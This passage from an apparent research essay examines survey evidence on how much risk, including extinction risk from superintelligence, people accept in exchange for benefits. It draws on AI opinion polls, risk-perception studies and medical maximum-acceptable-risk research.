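| Everyone's real income is ten times higher | 39% | 19% |
| Building superintelligence | 6% | 75% |

These figures are rough. Each question went to between 200 and 500 people, and with 300 respondents the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. That is small enough to distinguish 66% from 51%, but not 38% from 39%. The polling company's terms prevented the author from naming it, so nobody else can check how it recruits people. The company also objected to a clause in the immortality question that let people die whenever they wished, so the author replaced it with a vaguer one about changing your mind.

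Several of the author's readers thought that people were rejecting offers that seemed too good to be true. One compared it to phoning people to ask whether they would like to halve the cost of their car insurance. Everyone would like that, but most would assume it was a trick and hang up. He suggested asking that question as a test, since nearly everyone who said no would be expressing disbelief. Another reader thought of a genie who grants wishes in a way that makes you regret them. People with that worry think the promised future might be worse than the present, which could push the value of the offer below 1 and their maximum acceptable risk to zero.

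Disbelief could explain why support fell when magic replaced the robots, but it can't explain all the results in the table. Living forever in perfect youth is surely as hard to believe in as a large pay rise, yet it was by far the most popular offer. Perhaps people accept an impossible premise more readily when the question is about themselves, or they want immortality much more than money.

A second explanation is that people value work and don't want a world that doesn't need theirs. One reader argued that many people find meaning in their jobs, and another that too little stress is as bad for us as too much. The tenfold income question partly tests this explanation, because it leaves everyone's job alone. Opposition was 19%, lower than for either version of the world without necessary work, so attachment to work may well account for some of the opposition to those worlds. But support for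 the tenfold income was still below 40%, and about 42% of people weren't sure. Something other than attachment to work kept them from saying yes, possibly worry about inequality or prices, even though the question adjusted for inflation.

The third explanation is that people may want immortality for themselves without wanting it for everyone. The answers on life extension seem to support this, since 66% would take it for themselves but only 35% would make it a top priority for humanity. However, the second question also sets a higher bar, because people can favour something without making it a top priority. A personal offer isn't always popular either, as only 27% wanted to be preserved and revived, although the scenario in that question also ended in living forever.

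Larger polls have found a gap between self and society too. In the October poll that The Pulse of NH covers, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society. Eom and colleagues found a gap for risk, which 48.6% of people rated highly for society and only 24.1% for themselves, but almost none for benefits, which about 25% rated highly in both cases. People can reasonably think that AI will take other people's jobs and not their own, but extinction would include them, so survey questions about personal risk may measure something quite different from the risk in a trade-off question.

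Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily. They could randomly assign respondents to read about the same benefit going to themselves, to their country or to everyone, then ask each respondent how likely the benefit is to arrive. The answers would give an estimate of *q*, which researchers could use to correct for disbelief instead of mistaking it for fear.

### What the German ratings can predict

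Philipp Brauner and his colleagues at RWTH Aachen University have done the most detailed work on how judgments of AI's risks and benefits combine. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, 1,100 Germans each rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI raises living standards". They used six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value, meaning whether the outcome would be positive or negative if it came about. Rescaled to run from −100% to +100%, the ratings averaged +34.7% for risk, −5.2% for usefulness and −19.7% for overall value. "AI improves our health" had the highest overall value, at +23.8%, and misuse by criminals had the lowest, at −66.1%.

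The researchers then used a statistical method called regression to find the weights at which the risk and benefit ratings best predicted overall value. Across the 71 statements, risk had a weight of −0.490 and benefit +0.672 (the paper's abstract gives −0.504 and +0.710). Together they predicted more than 96% of the variation in overall value. That figure is so high partly because each statement's score averages roughly 230 people's ratings, which cancels out most of their disagreement.

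In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared the German public with 119 academic AI experts. This time they averaged each person's ratings over all the statements that person saw, and checked whether people who rated AI as riskier also valued it less.

| | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Benefit weight ÷ risk weight |
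|---|---|---|---|
| German public | −0.361 | +0.703 | 1.95 |
| AI experts | −0.195 | +0.623 | 3.19 |

If two members of the public rate AI as equally useful but one rates its risk 20 points higher, the weights predict that this person will rate its overall value about 7 points lower. They would have to rate the benefit about 10 points higher to cancel that out, while an expert would have to rate it only 6 points higher. The experts also rated AI as less risky and more useful, so their more positive view came from both their ratings of risk and benefit and the weight they gave to each.

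The result for the experts is less certain than the result for the public. The researchers invited about 450 AI researchers and encouraged them to pass the invitation on, and most of those who took part worked in Germany. Eleven participants said they had only basic knowledge of AI. The experts' risk weight is uncertain enough that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8. The experts probably give risk less weight than the public does, but how much less is unclear.

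These weights compare points on a rating scale, and nobody knows what those points mean in lives or probabilities, so the weights don't show that the public would accept two units of risk for each unit of benefit. Respondents rated AI's misuse by criminals, at 68.4%, as riskier than its escape from human control. That ranking makes sense if they were thinking about what was likely to happen to them, but not if the scale is supposed to measure how much humanity stands to lose.

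If someone gave AI the maximum rating for both risk and benefit, the public's weights would predict an overall value of about +31%. This prediction extends the formula beyond the answers it came from, so it doesn't show that people would approve of the worst possible risk if the benefit were large enough. People who saw great risk tended to see little benefit, so few respondents gave the answers needed to study the trade-off, which are very high ratings for both.

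No one varied the benefit to see how answers would change. The regression compares people who find AI useful with people who don't, and those groups differ in many other ways, so it can't show whether a sceptic would tolerate more risk if AI cured cancer. The question about overall value also asked people to assume that the development had already come true, so the answers don't account for its probability.

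Finally, the benefit and value ratings may measure nearly the same thing. Among the public, people's average ratings of usefulness and overall value had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who have just called something useful will probably call it positive as well. This would give benefit a large weight even among people who would never accept any risk of extinction for it. A regression also fits one pair of weights to everybody, so it can't identify those people.

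## How acceptable risk rises with benefit for existing technologies

People already live with technologies that kill some of their users and some bystanders. Since the 1960s, engineers and psychologists have looked for a rule relating the risk people accept from a technology to the benefit they get from it. With such a rule, researchers could predict how answers to a trade-off question should change as the benefit offered grows. Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed one in 1969.

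### Starr's cube rule

Starr assumed that a society's behavior shows which risks it accepts, an approach researchers call revealed preferences. Without surveying anyone, he estimated a death rate and a money value for each of several activities, then looked for a pattern. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the two assumptions behind this approach: that national accident records show consistent patterns, and that the preferences they reveal last long enough to predict later ones.

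Part of Starr's evidence came from mining, where accident rates rose roughly with the cube of the wage. He saw a similar pattern across other activities and wrote that acceptable risk appeared to be "crudely proportional to the third power of the benefits". If so, doubling the benefit of a technology would multiply the risk people accept from it by about eight.

Starr's cube rule is much steeper than the standard-gamble formula. If the gain doubled, a person who accepts a 5% risk of extinction would accept about 9.5% under that formula and 40% under the cube rule. Someone who starts at 12.5% would accept 100% under the cube rule, which means agreeing to certain extinction in return for twice the benefit. Starr was writing about accidents that kill a small share of the population, where the risk never reaches 100%, but applying his rule to extinction would require changing it.

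Starr also concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. If that ratio held for individuals, someone who would accept a 10% risk of death from an operation they chose would accept only a 0.01% risk from a project that other people imposed on them for the same benefit. Most people have no say in whether a company builds superintelligence, so the 0.01% figure would be the relevant one for them.

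### The same data, fitted again

Otway and Cohen went back to Starr's own numbers and fitted new curves to each group.

| Group | Power of the benefit that fits best | Effect of doubling the benefit on accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's rule | 3 | 8 times |
| Miners, counting only pay for danger | about 1 | about 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 1.8 | about 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | about 6 | about 64 times |

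The mining result changed because most of a miner's wage pays for the work rather than the danger. Otway and Cohen put basic pay in 1967 at about $2.00 an hour, and when they subtracted it, risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay. Suppose one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another, with twice the accident rate, pays $3.00. The whole wage is only 20% higher at the second mine, so risk appears to rise with nearly the fourth power of the wage. But after subtracting basic pay, the pay for danger doubles from $0.50 to $1.00, in proportion to the risk.

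Factors other than danger also affected wages. Larger coal mines generally paid more than small ones, even though they had fewer accidents. In 1971, Connolly and Mazur added other mining industries and more US states, and concluded that the data didn't justify inferring any relationship between danger and wages.

The curve for involuntary risks has even weaker support, since it rests on three points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. (Starr's graph also included natural hazards, but he gave them no benefit and placed them arbitrarily.) Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it. Otway and Cohen used the industry's own contribution to the economy and got $100 at most. They didn't claim that either figure was right. But under the cube rule, a tenfold difference in benefit means a thousandfold difference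 in accepted risk, which is as large as the gap Starr claimed between voluntary and involuntary risks. If the lower figure is correct and voluntary activities follow the cube rule, people accept about as much risk from electricity as from a voluntary activity of the same value.

A more basic problem with inferring acceptance from death rates is that people may not have known the risks or had any alternative. Starr observed that car travel had spread as it became safer, and took the death rate at which it levelled off to be society's judgment of what was acceptable. Otway and Cohen pointed out that Americans' disposable income had grown about fourfold while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, so car travel may have spread because more people could afford a car. For extinction, there are no past cases from which to infer what risk people accept.

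Starr had attached caveats to his curves, and Otway and Cohen were mainly worried about readers who treated them as laws of behaviour.

### Asking how safe is safe enough

In "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly about acceptable risk. The participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the study and repeats it almost unchanged with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

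Both studies covered the same 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, skiing, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's benefit to society and ignored the risks, while the others rated the risk of death and ignored the benefits. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice the risk or benefit of the lowest item.

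Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be. If they said it was too high, they gave the number of times safer the item should be, and if they said it was lower than it needed to be, the number of times riskier it could be. The researchers divided the risk score by this factor to get an acceptable risk. In 2013, for example, motor vehicles had a risk score of 50 and the people who had rated risks wanted them 7.9 times safer, so their acceptable risk was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3.

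In 1978 acceptable risk rose only weakly with benefit. The correlation was 0.42 among participants who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for about 18% and 10% of the variation in acceptable risk, respectively. With only 30 items, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.31 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

In 2013 even this weak relationship was absent, as the two correlations were −0.19 and −0.12 and neither was distinguishable from zero. Participants in 2013 ranked the benefits and risks of the 30 items much as the earlier group had, with rank correlations of 0.91 for benefit and 0.83 for risk, but they demanded less safety. Only about a quarter of their judgments were that an item should be safer, compared with half in 1978, and two-thirds were that the present risk was acceptable. The actual risks of many of the items had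 fallen by then. The earlier Oregon participants may also have been unusually demanding, since Fischhoff and his colleagues described the League as "generally liberal, environmentally minded".

A few of the 2013 scores suggest that the measure was also flawed. The last two columns come from the people who rated risks.

| | Benefit | Risk | Times safer it should be | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
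| Smoking | 13 | 56 | 1.0 | 59.0 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 1.1 | 67.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 | 1.6 | 12.2 |
| Electric power | 86 | 33 | 1.1 | 30.6 |

Smoking had the lowest benefit of all 30 items and the second-highest acceptable risk, though participants surely didn't think cigarettes were worth more deaths than vaccines. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable if making the activity safer wasn't worth restricting or changing it. Someone who thinks adults should be free to smoke would therefore rate the present risk of smoking as acceptable. As a result, the most dangerous activities can end up with the highest acceptable risks whatever their benefits. Trade-off questions mostly avoid this problem because they are about a new risk, not one people are used to.

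Some of the averages are hard to believe. The same group of 33 people wanted skiing to be 12.1 times safer but mountain climbing only 2.3 times safer. A few very large answers could have produced that difference.

### Voluntariness and dread

Participants in both studies also rated the items on nine characteristics, including how voluntary the risk was and how much gut-level dread it caused. In the 1978 study, perceived risk barely correlated with voluntariness (0.08) but correlated fairly strongly with dread (0.64). Starr's claim was about the risk people accept, not the risk they perceive, so these correlations don't refute it.

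Voluntariness mattered more in 2013. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other characteristics constant, each step towards the involuntary end of a seven-point scale was associated with 10.2 more points of perceived risk and 15.6 more points of benefit. They suggest that a society is more likely to impose a risky technology on its members when the benefit is large. That makes Starr's comparison harder to interpret, because imposed technologies will usually also be more beneficial. It is also unclear which technologies count as imposed, since participants rated motor vehicles and commercial aviation, two of the three that Starr classed as involuntary, as more voluntary than not.

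The researchers reduced the nine characteristics to two broader ones, dread and unknown risk. In 2013 a technology scored high on dread if its risks were catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and to some extent involuntary, and high on unknown risk if its dangers were new, delayed and poorly understood. Extinction from AI would presumably be close to the top of both scales.

In the 2013 results, dread went with higher perceived risk but had no clear effect on acceptable risk. People did accept less risk from technologies with unknown dangers. Adding benefit to dread and unknown dangers didn't improve the prediction of acceptable risk, although it had in 1978. But because acceptable risk was so often the same as the present risk, these results are little evidence of how people would respond if offered a dreaded new technology. Also, none of the 30 items threatened everybody. Even the worst accidents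 with nuclear power, the most dreaded item, leave most people alive.

### When a benefit makes the risk look smaller

A larger benefit might fail to raise acceptable risk because people don't care enough about it, or because the survey measured the wrong thing. A trade-off question can also overstate how much a benefit raises acceptable risk, if the benefit makes people think the risk is smaller.

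Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who judge a technology to be high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. They linked this to whether a person liked the technology overall. The German ratings of AI had the same inverse relationship between risk and benefit. You might expect the two to rise together among technologies in use, since people would usually prohibit something both dangerous and useless.

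Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a technology, such as nuclear power, by consulting the general feeling they already have about it. They cite the 1978 study as an early example of an inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, though Fox-Glassman and Weber report no significant relationship in either 1978 or 2013. Different people gave the risk and benefit ratings in those studies, so one person's feelings couldn't influence both.

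If people rely on a general feeling to judge risk and benefit, they should rely on it more when they have little time to think. Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian students rate the risk and benefit of 23 items, and about half the students had only 5.2 seconds per rating. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who rated its benefit higher also rated its risk lower. The average correlation was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcohol, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

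Their second experiment is closer to a trade-off question because it changed what people knew about the benefit or the risk. University of Oregon students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. (The paper gives the sample as 213 in one place and 219 in another.) Each text discussed only the benefits or only the risks, and argued that they were either high or low.

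One text presented nuclear power as low-risk by describing its safety record, its federal inspectors and the way the plants are built. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of the benefit also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits.

The texts changed the intended rating in only half of the 657 attempts. When they did, the student's other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved in the opposite direction 23%.

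In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They published their analysis plan beforehand.

| What the text argued | Average change in the rating it didn't mention |
|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Benefits are low | No clear change in risk |
| Risks are high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
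| Risks are low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |

The first row should worry anyone who plans to ask about cures and extinction. People who were told only that the technology was useful, not that it was safe, rated it as less risky on average. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment shows that feelings cause this effect. People may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". The effect matters more than its cause for anyone asking a trade-off question.

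Someone who would accept at most a 7% risk of extinction for a cure for every disease might still say yes when a survey states the risk as 10%, because the project sounds so good that they think the real risk is about 6%. If fewer people say yes in another group that is offered a smaller benefit, it will look as though people accept more risk for more benefit, when the larger benefit may only have made them think the risk was lower.

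Describing the danger can also distort answers. In the replication, reading about high risks changed people's view of the benefits more than reading about high benefits changed their view of the risks. So a respondent who reads that everyone might die could reject the trade because they have started to doubt the cures.

Neither effect is certain to hold in a question with explicit odds. Participants rated how risky nuclear power was in general, without being given a probability, and "10%" leaves less room for interpretation than "risky". Efendic and colleagues had 192 people read about both risks and benefits, as respondents to a trade-off question do, but excluded this group because its answers couldn't test the inverse relationship.

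### A check for discounted risk

To find out whether respondents accept the stated risk or discount it, a researcher could also measure how high they believe the risk is. The researcher would tell all respondents that the project carries a 10% risk of extinction, and randomly vary whether success brings a modest benefit, such as a cure for one disease, or cures for all diseases. Half of each group would vote on the project. The other half would estimate the chance that everyone would die if it went ahead. It's better to get the estimates from people who haven't voted, because someone who has just voted yes has a reason to give a low one.

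Suppose 20% of people vote for a project when its benefit is modest and 35% when its benefit is large. If the average risk estimate is 10% in both cases, people have probably accepted more risk for more benefit. If it drops from 10% to 6% when the benefit is large, the extra votes might come from people discounting the risk, but they might also come from people who would accept more of it.

To separate those two explanations, the researcher needs another group, which is offered the large benefit at a higher stated risk. If people offered the large benefit believe the risk is only six-tenths of the stated figure, a stated risk of about 17% should produce a believed risk of 10%. The researcher would need to check this by asking a few more people to estimate the risk. If support in this group falls back to 20%, the larger benefit raised support only by making the danger seem smaller. If support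 stays at 35%, people accept more risk in exchange for the larger benefit. A result in between would mean that both effects were present, and would show roughly how much each contributed.

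## Medical studies of the risk of death people accept for a cure

Patients in medical studies see a probability of death next to a description of what the treatment would do for them. This makes their answers much closer to answers to a trade-off question than the ratings of skiing and nuclear power, which people gave without seeing a probability of death.

### A cure for HIV

In *What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV*, Murray, Kratka and colleagues (2019) surveyed 200 patients in stable health at two Boston hospitals and found that many would accept a high risk of death for a cure. This is surprising because people with HIV who take antiretroviral drugs can expect to live almost as long as anyone else. A cure would spare them the drugs and perhaps improve their health a little.

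The patients read about a treatment that kills some of the people who take it and cures the rest. They said whether they would take it at a 1 in 100 chance of death, then at a 99 in 100 chance, with 100 cartoon figures to show the odds. After these warm-up questions, they gave the largest chance of death they would accept.

At a 1% risk of death, 73% of patients would definitely or probably take the treatment and 16% would not. The median highest risk that patients would accept was 10%. About a quarter would accept a risk of 50% or more, and a tenth would accept 90% or more, while 18% would accept no risk.

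Some patients gave inconsistent answers. At a 99% risk of death, 26% said they would take the treatment, but only 10% later gave a limit of 90% or higher. Murray and colleagues classed 24 of the 179 people who gave a limit as inconsistent. They counted only people who contradicted an answer of "definitely", so the real number is probably higher.

The patients also rated their health on a scale from 0 (equivalent to being dead) to 100 (the best health for someone their age). On average, they expected to be at 77.7 in five years if they stayed on their drugs and at 89.1 if cured. If we treat these ratings as measures of how much the patients value each outcome, the standard-gamble formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of death of 1 − 77.7/89.1, or about 13%, which is close to the median answer.

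The formula is much less accurate for individuals. Under the formula, a patient near those averages who expects one more point of health from the cure should accept about one more percentage point of risk. In the survey, the increase was about a quarter of a percentage point, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. They suggest that patients' trouble with the risk question could explain this. Careless health ratings would also make the increase smaller. Either way, it would be unwise to infer how much one person values the cure from the risk limit they state.

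Patients' fears about life without the cure better predicted how much risk of death they would accept. Patients who estimated a 10-percentage-point higher chance of serious side effects from existing drugs accepted about 2 points more risk. Many were too pessimistic about those drugs. For example, 41% thought there was at least a 50% chance that the virus would stop responding to treatment within 20 years. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which the three original types of drug had all failed in fewer than 10% of patients after ten years.

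In an earlier survey by Tsevat and colleagues, which Kemper describes in *The Will to Live*, patients with HIV would accept an average 20% risk of death for perfect health, but 41% of them wouldn't accept a risk above 1 in 200. The other 59% must therefore have averaged about 34%, so few patients may have chosen a risk near 20%. The answers also depended on the method. When asked how many years of life they would give up for excellent health, patients would trade at most 5% of their remaining life expectancy. A 20% risk of immediate death reduces life expectancy by 20%, four times as much.

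### From repeated choices to a maximum acceptable risk

Discrete choice experiments ask patients to choose between treatments instead of asking them for a number. The economist F. Reed Johnson and his colleagues used them to study Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Some drugs for it carry a small risk of a fatal infection, lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system), or PML, a brain infection that kills or disables.

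In Johnson, Ozdemir and colleagues' *Weighing Treatment Benefits Against Treatment Risks* (2006), 357 members of an online panel who said they had Crohn's disease repeatedly chose between two hypothetical treatments. The treatments differed in the severity of daily symptoms, the chance of serious complications, the time between flare-ups, the need for steroids, and the risk of each of the three dangers.

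The researchers turn such choices into a maximum acceptable risk by giving every treatment a score, made up of a weight for each of its features, and finding the weights that best predict what patients chose. With invented weights, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Estimate the weight of the benefit. Suppose that going from severe symptoms to remission, meaning few or no symptoms, adds 1.2 to a treatment's score.
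2. Estimate the weight of the risk. Suppose that each percentage point of added death risk changes the score by −0.1.
3. Divide the first by the size of the second. 1.2 ÷ 0.1 = 12, so a 12-percentage-point risk of death exactly cancels the benefit.

The score has no natural unit, but the division removes it. In the usual statistical model, a logit, the gap between two scores also gives the share of choices that should go to each option. If the alternative is to stay as you are, with severe symptoms and no added risk, the invented weights predict this:

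| Added risk of death | Score compared with staying as you are | Share choosing the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.2 | 77% |
| 6% | +0.6 | 65% |
| 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 18% | −0.6 | 35% |

So 12% is the risk at which choices would split evenly, and it may not be any actual patient's limit. The model also predicts that 23% of choices would reject a free and safe remission, because it allows for mistakes and for reasons that the survey didn't cover.

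The division in the third step assumes that patients give every percentage point of risk the same weight. That assumption fails if they care especially about going from no risk to some risk. If the first point subtracted 0.5 from the benefit and each later point subtracted 0.1, the benefit would reach zero at 8 points instead of 12.

Van Houtven, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Eliciting Benefit–Risk Preferences and Probability-Weighted Utility Using Choice-Format Conjoint Analysis*, tested with 570 Crohn's patients whether the weight people give a risk rises in a straight line with its probability. They fitted models that didn't require a straight line, and concluded that researchers should allow for other patterns. Their estimates of the ten-year risk of death that patients would accept for a fairly modest improvement, from moderate to mild symptoms, ranged from 2.6% to 7.1%.

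The assumption also fails when risks are large, because a patient who dies gets no benefit from the treatment. In the invented example, certain death would lower the score by 10 points and remission would raise it by 1.2. Dividing 1.2 by 10 gives a limit of 12%, while the standard-gamble formula, which counts the benefit only if the patient survives, gives 10.7%. The difference is small here, but if the benefit were worth 12 points, division would give an impossible 120% and the formula about 55%. A promise to end all disease and ageing could easily be large enough for the difference to matter.

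Gonzalez and Boeri (2021), in *The impact of the risk functional form assumptions on maximum acceptable risk*, analysed 187 people's choices about drugs to delay the spread of cancer to the bones. The estimated maximum risk people would accept depended on how the researchers assumed risk affects a treatment's value, and even small differences in the estimate could change whether a drug looked acceptable.

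### Whether a larger benefit buys more risk

Johnson's group reported annual limits in *Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences* (2007), given as ranges across the three dangers. In the 2006 abstract, the group reported ten-year limits for PML alone.

| Improvement in daily symptoms | Acceptable risk per year | Acceptable risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Severe to remission | 0.69% to 0.81% | 7.2% |
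| Moderate to remission | 0.39% to 0.55% | 4.7% |

Patients accepted roughly one and a half times as much risk for the larger improvement as for the smaller one. The larger improvement is three steps on the scale of severe, moderate, mild and remission, and the smaller is two, so the risk patients accepted rose roughly in proportion to the number of steps. But we don't know whether patients thought the steps were equally large.

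An increase was also to be expected. The weight for going from severe symptoms to remission is the weight for going from severe to moderate symptoms plus the weight for going from moderate symptoms to remission. The larger improvement therefore gets the higher limit as long as patients prefer moderate symptoms to severe ones. So this result isn't much evidence that someone who saw only one offer would accept more risk if that offer were better.

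Three of the eight people who wrote the 2006 abstract worked for Elan Pharmaceuticals, one of the companies that developed natalizumab, a drug that can cause PML. The abstract concludes that the highest risks patients would accept were well above the rates of harm from natalizumab. That conclusion suited the company, though other researchers have also found that patients with bowel disease tolerate sizeable risks.

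Years of good health make a better test, since five years is more than three times as long as one and a half. In *Inflammatory bowel disease patients' willingness to accept medication risk to avoid future relapse*, Bewtra, Fairchild and colleagues (2015) offered 202 patients treatments that would delay their next relapse by different lengths of time.

| Time until next relapse | Acceptable risk of serious infection | Acceptable risk of lymphoma | Lymphoma risk per relapse-free year |
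|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 11% | 0.7% | 0.47% |
| 5 years | 28% | 1.8% | 0.36% |
| 10 years | no significant change | no significant change | about 0.18%, if still 1.8% |

The risk patients accepted rose by a factor of about 2.6 as the relapse-free time rose by a factor of 3.3, then more or less stopped rising. When accepted risks are this low, the standard-gamble formula predicts that they increase almost in proportion to the gain. The formula can fit these answers only if patients value ten years without a relapse little more than five. This is possible, because they may care less about the distant future, expect better drugs within five years, or doubt that any drug would work for ten.

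Lymphoma is not always fatal, so the 1.8% figure isn't an accepted risk of death. It may also be an extrapolation. Fairchild, Bewtra and Johnson (2015), in *Where patients stand depends on where they sit*, describe what appears to be the same survey, and the highest lymphoma risk it showed patients was 1%. *Parent Preferences for Delaying Insulin Dependence in Children at Risk of Stage III Type 1 Diabetes* warns of the same problem in its own estimates, which put parents' limits for serious infection as high as 7.1%, although the survey showed them no risk above 6%.

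According to *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis* (2024), a later study of another bowel disease, patients would accept a 0.7% risk of cancer to raise their chance of remission from 20% to 40%, the same risk to raise it from 40% to 60%, and about twice that risk to raise it from 20% to 60%. For each of the three risks in the study, the accepted level and its margin of error are identical for the two 20-point increases. This is probably because the researchers' model gave every percentage point of remission the same weight, which would force accepted risk to rise in proportion to the chance of remission gained.

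Bewtra's result is therefore the most useful one for surveys about AI risk. If patients accept no more risk for ten good years than for five, respondents may not accept much more risk for the 1,400-year lifespan in Bostrom's calculation than for a 700-year one.

### How present illness changes the answer

Sicker people usually have more to gain from a cure, and in several studies they accepted more risk. In Murray's survey, patients whose quality of life was 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 accepted about 4 percentage points more risk of death, although the link was no longer statistically clear after adjustment for other differences. NATAP, an HIV information service, reports an international survey of 982 people with HIV. Those with a low count of the immune cells that the virus destroys had about twice the odds of accepting "substantial risks" in research towards a cure. In Johnson's 2006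 abstract, Crohn's patients with a worse quality of life also accepted more risk.

A patient in the British interview study *Advanced therapy options, choice, access, and treatment empowerment for inflammatory bowel disease* said, "If you're ill you're willing to take more chances and risks".

Fairchild and colleagues found the opposite. To delay a relapse for five years, patients in remission would accept about twice the risk of infection and lymphoma that patients with active symptoms would. Healio (2016) reports that 70% of Bewtra's sample had few or no symptoms, so most of them were in this healthier group.

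The two findings may differ because the studies offered different benefits. Johnson's patients could get rid of symptoms, while Fairchild's could delay their next relapse, which appeals most to people who are currently well. Fairchild and colleagues suggest that people in remission may be especially averse to losing their health, while people with symptoms may have got used to them. Those with symptoms may also have dismissed the offer as unrealistic because their current drugs weren't working.

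An AI that ended disease would relieve people who are ill and protect people who are well, so healthy respondents would not necessarily accept less risk for it. Researchers should record respondents' health and specify whether the survey question offers relief or protection.

*Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)* reports a survey on whether people would join probably hazardous research to help find an HIV cure if they had less than six months to live. Among respondents with HIV, 71% said they would take part, as did 41% of those without it, who would not benefit from a cure themselves. Both groups would have risked a few months of life at most. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a patient with severe heart disease depends on people believing they have similarly little to lose, and most people with decades ahead of them probably don't.

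Averages also combine patients with very different preferences. *Beware the Law of Averages* sorted 811 Crohn's patients into three groups by their attitudes to risk, and symptom severity helped predict which group a patient belonged to. In *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn's disease* (2020), most of the 155 patients mainly wanted the drug most likely to keep them well, but a smaller group would accept a somewhat lower chance of staying well to avoid infection and cancer.

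### Choosing for a child or a patient

Parents and doctors often accept risks on other people's behalf. Johnson's group found that whether they are more cautious than patients are for themselves depends on how ill the patient is.

In *Are Adults More Averse to Treatment Risks for Their Children Than They Are for Themselves?* (2006), Johnson, Ozdemir and colleagues compared 357 adult Crohn's patients with 105 parents of children who had the disease. For relief from severe symptoms, the parents accepted more risk than the patients did in seven of nine comparisons. For relief from moderate symptoms, they accepted less in all six. In a later paper with 150 parents, *Are Adult Patients More Tolerant of Treatment Risks Than Parents of Juvenile Patients?* (2009), the group concluded that parents were about as tolerant of risk for their children as adult patients were for themselves. Both findings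 can be true, since the opposite differences for severe and moderate symptoms could cancel out.

Johnson, Hauber and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative benefit-risk tradeoff preferences for Crohn's disease treatments*, report that doctors would accept more than twice as much risk of death as patients to get from severe to moderate Crohn's symptoms. Patients would accept 50% more risk than doctors to get from moderate to mild symptoms. Patients would also accept some extra risk to get from mild symptoms to remission, but doctors would accept none.

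People choosing for others seem to accept more risk in severe cases, and less in mild ones, than people choosing for themselves. Perhaps mild symptoms look tolerable to someone who doesn't have them. If officials thought about AI the same way, they would accept very little risk to improve comfortable lives, even where the people living them would accept more.

In *Patients', Parents', and Physicians' Risk-Benefit Trade-off Preferences for Crohn's Disease Treatments* (2007), 315 gastroenterologists chose treatments for a young, a middle-aged and an elderly patient. They accepted the least risk for the young patient and the most for the elderly one, perhaps because the young patient had more years of life to lose. For the middle-aged patient, their limits were mostly similar to those of actual patients, between 0.13% and 0.81% a year. An extinction risk falls on people of all ages at once,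 so nobody can set a higher limit for the old than for the young.

Some parents find even a 1% risk of death from treatment hard to accept when their child has a fatal disease. *Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* reports interviews with 17 parents of children with Duchenne, which gradually destroys the muscles. Seven found a 1% risk highly worrying or unacceptable, and parents with this worry found 1 in 100,000 more acceptable. Several parents wanted to wait until their child was old enough to help decide.

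Parents don't always accept more risk when their child's disease is more severe. In *Parental perception of treatment options for mucopolysaccharidosis* (2025), at least 70% of parents of children with a rare inherited disease rejected a risk of lymphatic cancer in exchange for a 50% chance of stopping the disease from progressing. Parents' views of specific risks were similar whether or not the disease affected the brain.

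In all these cases the person who bears the risk is also the one who might benefit. Relias Media's *IRBs Determine Acceptable Risk for Pediatric Studies* describes a survey about research that puts some patients at risk to benefit others. About half of respondents supported research that carried a 1% chance of death for children who already had a short time to live, if it could lead to treatments that extended the lives of future patients. Only a quarter would enrol their own child. Support grew with the value of the research to society.

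The gap between a half and a quarter matters for Kruger's vote. Some people approve of a risk as a policy when other families will bear it but would refuse it for their own. An AI project that could cause extinction would put everyone's children at risk, but respondents may overlook this if the question mentions only "humanity". A researcher could test this by adding "including you and your family" to half of the questionnaires.

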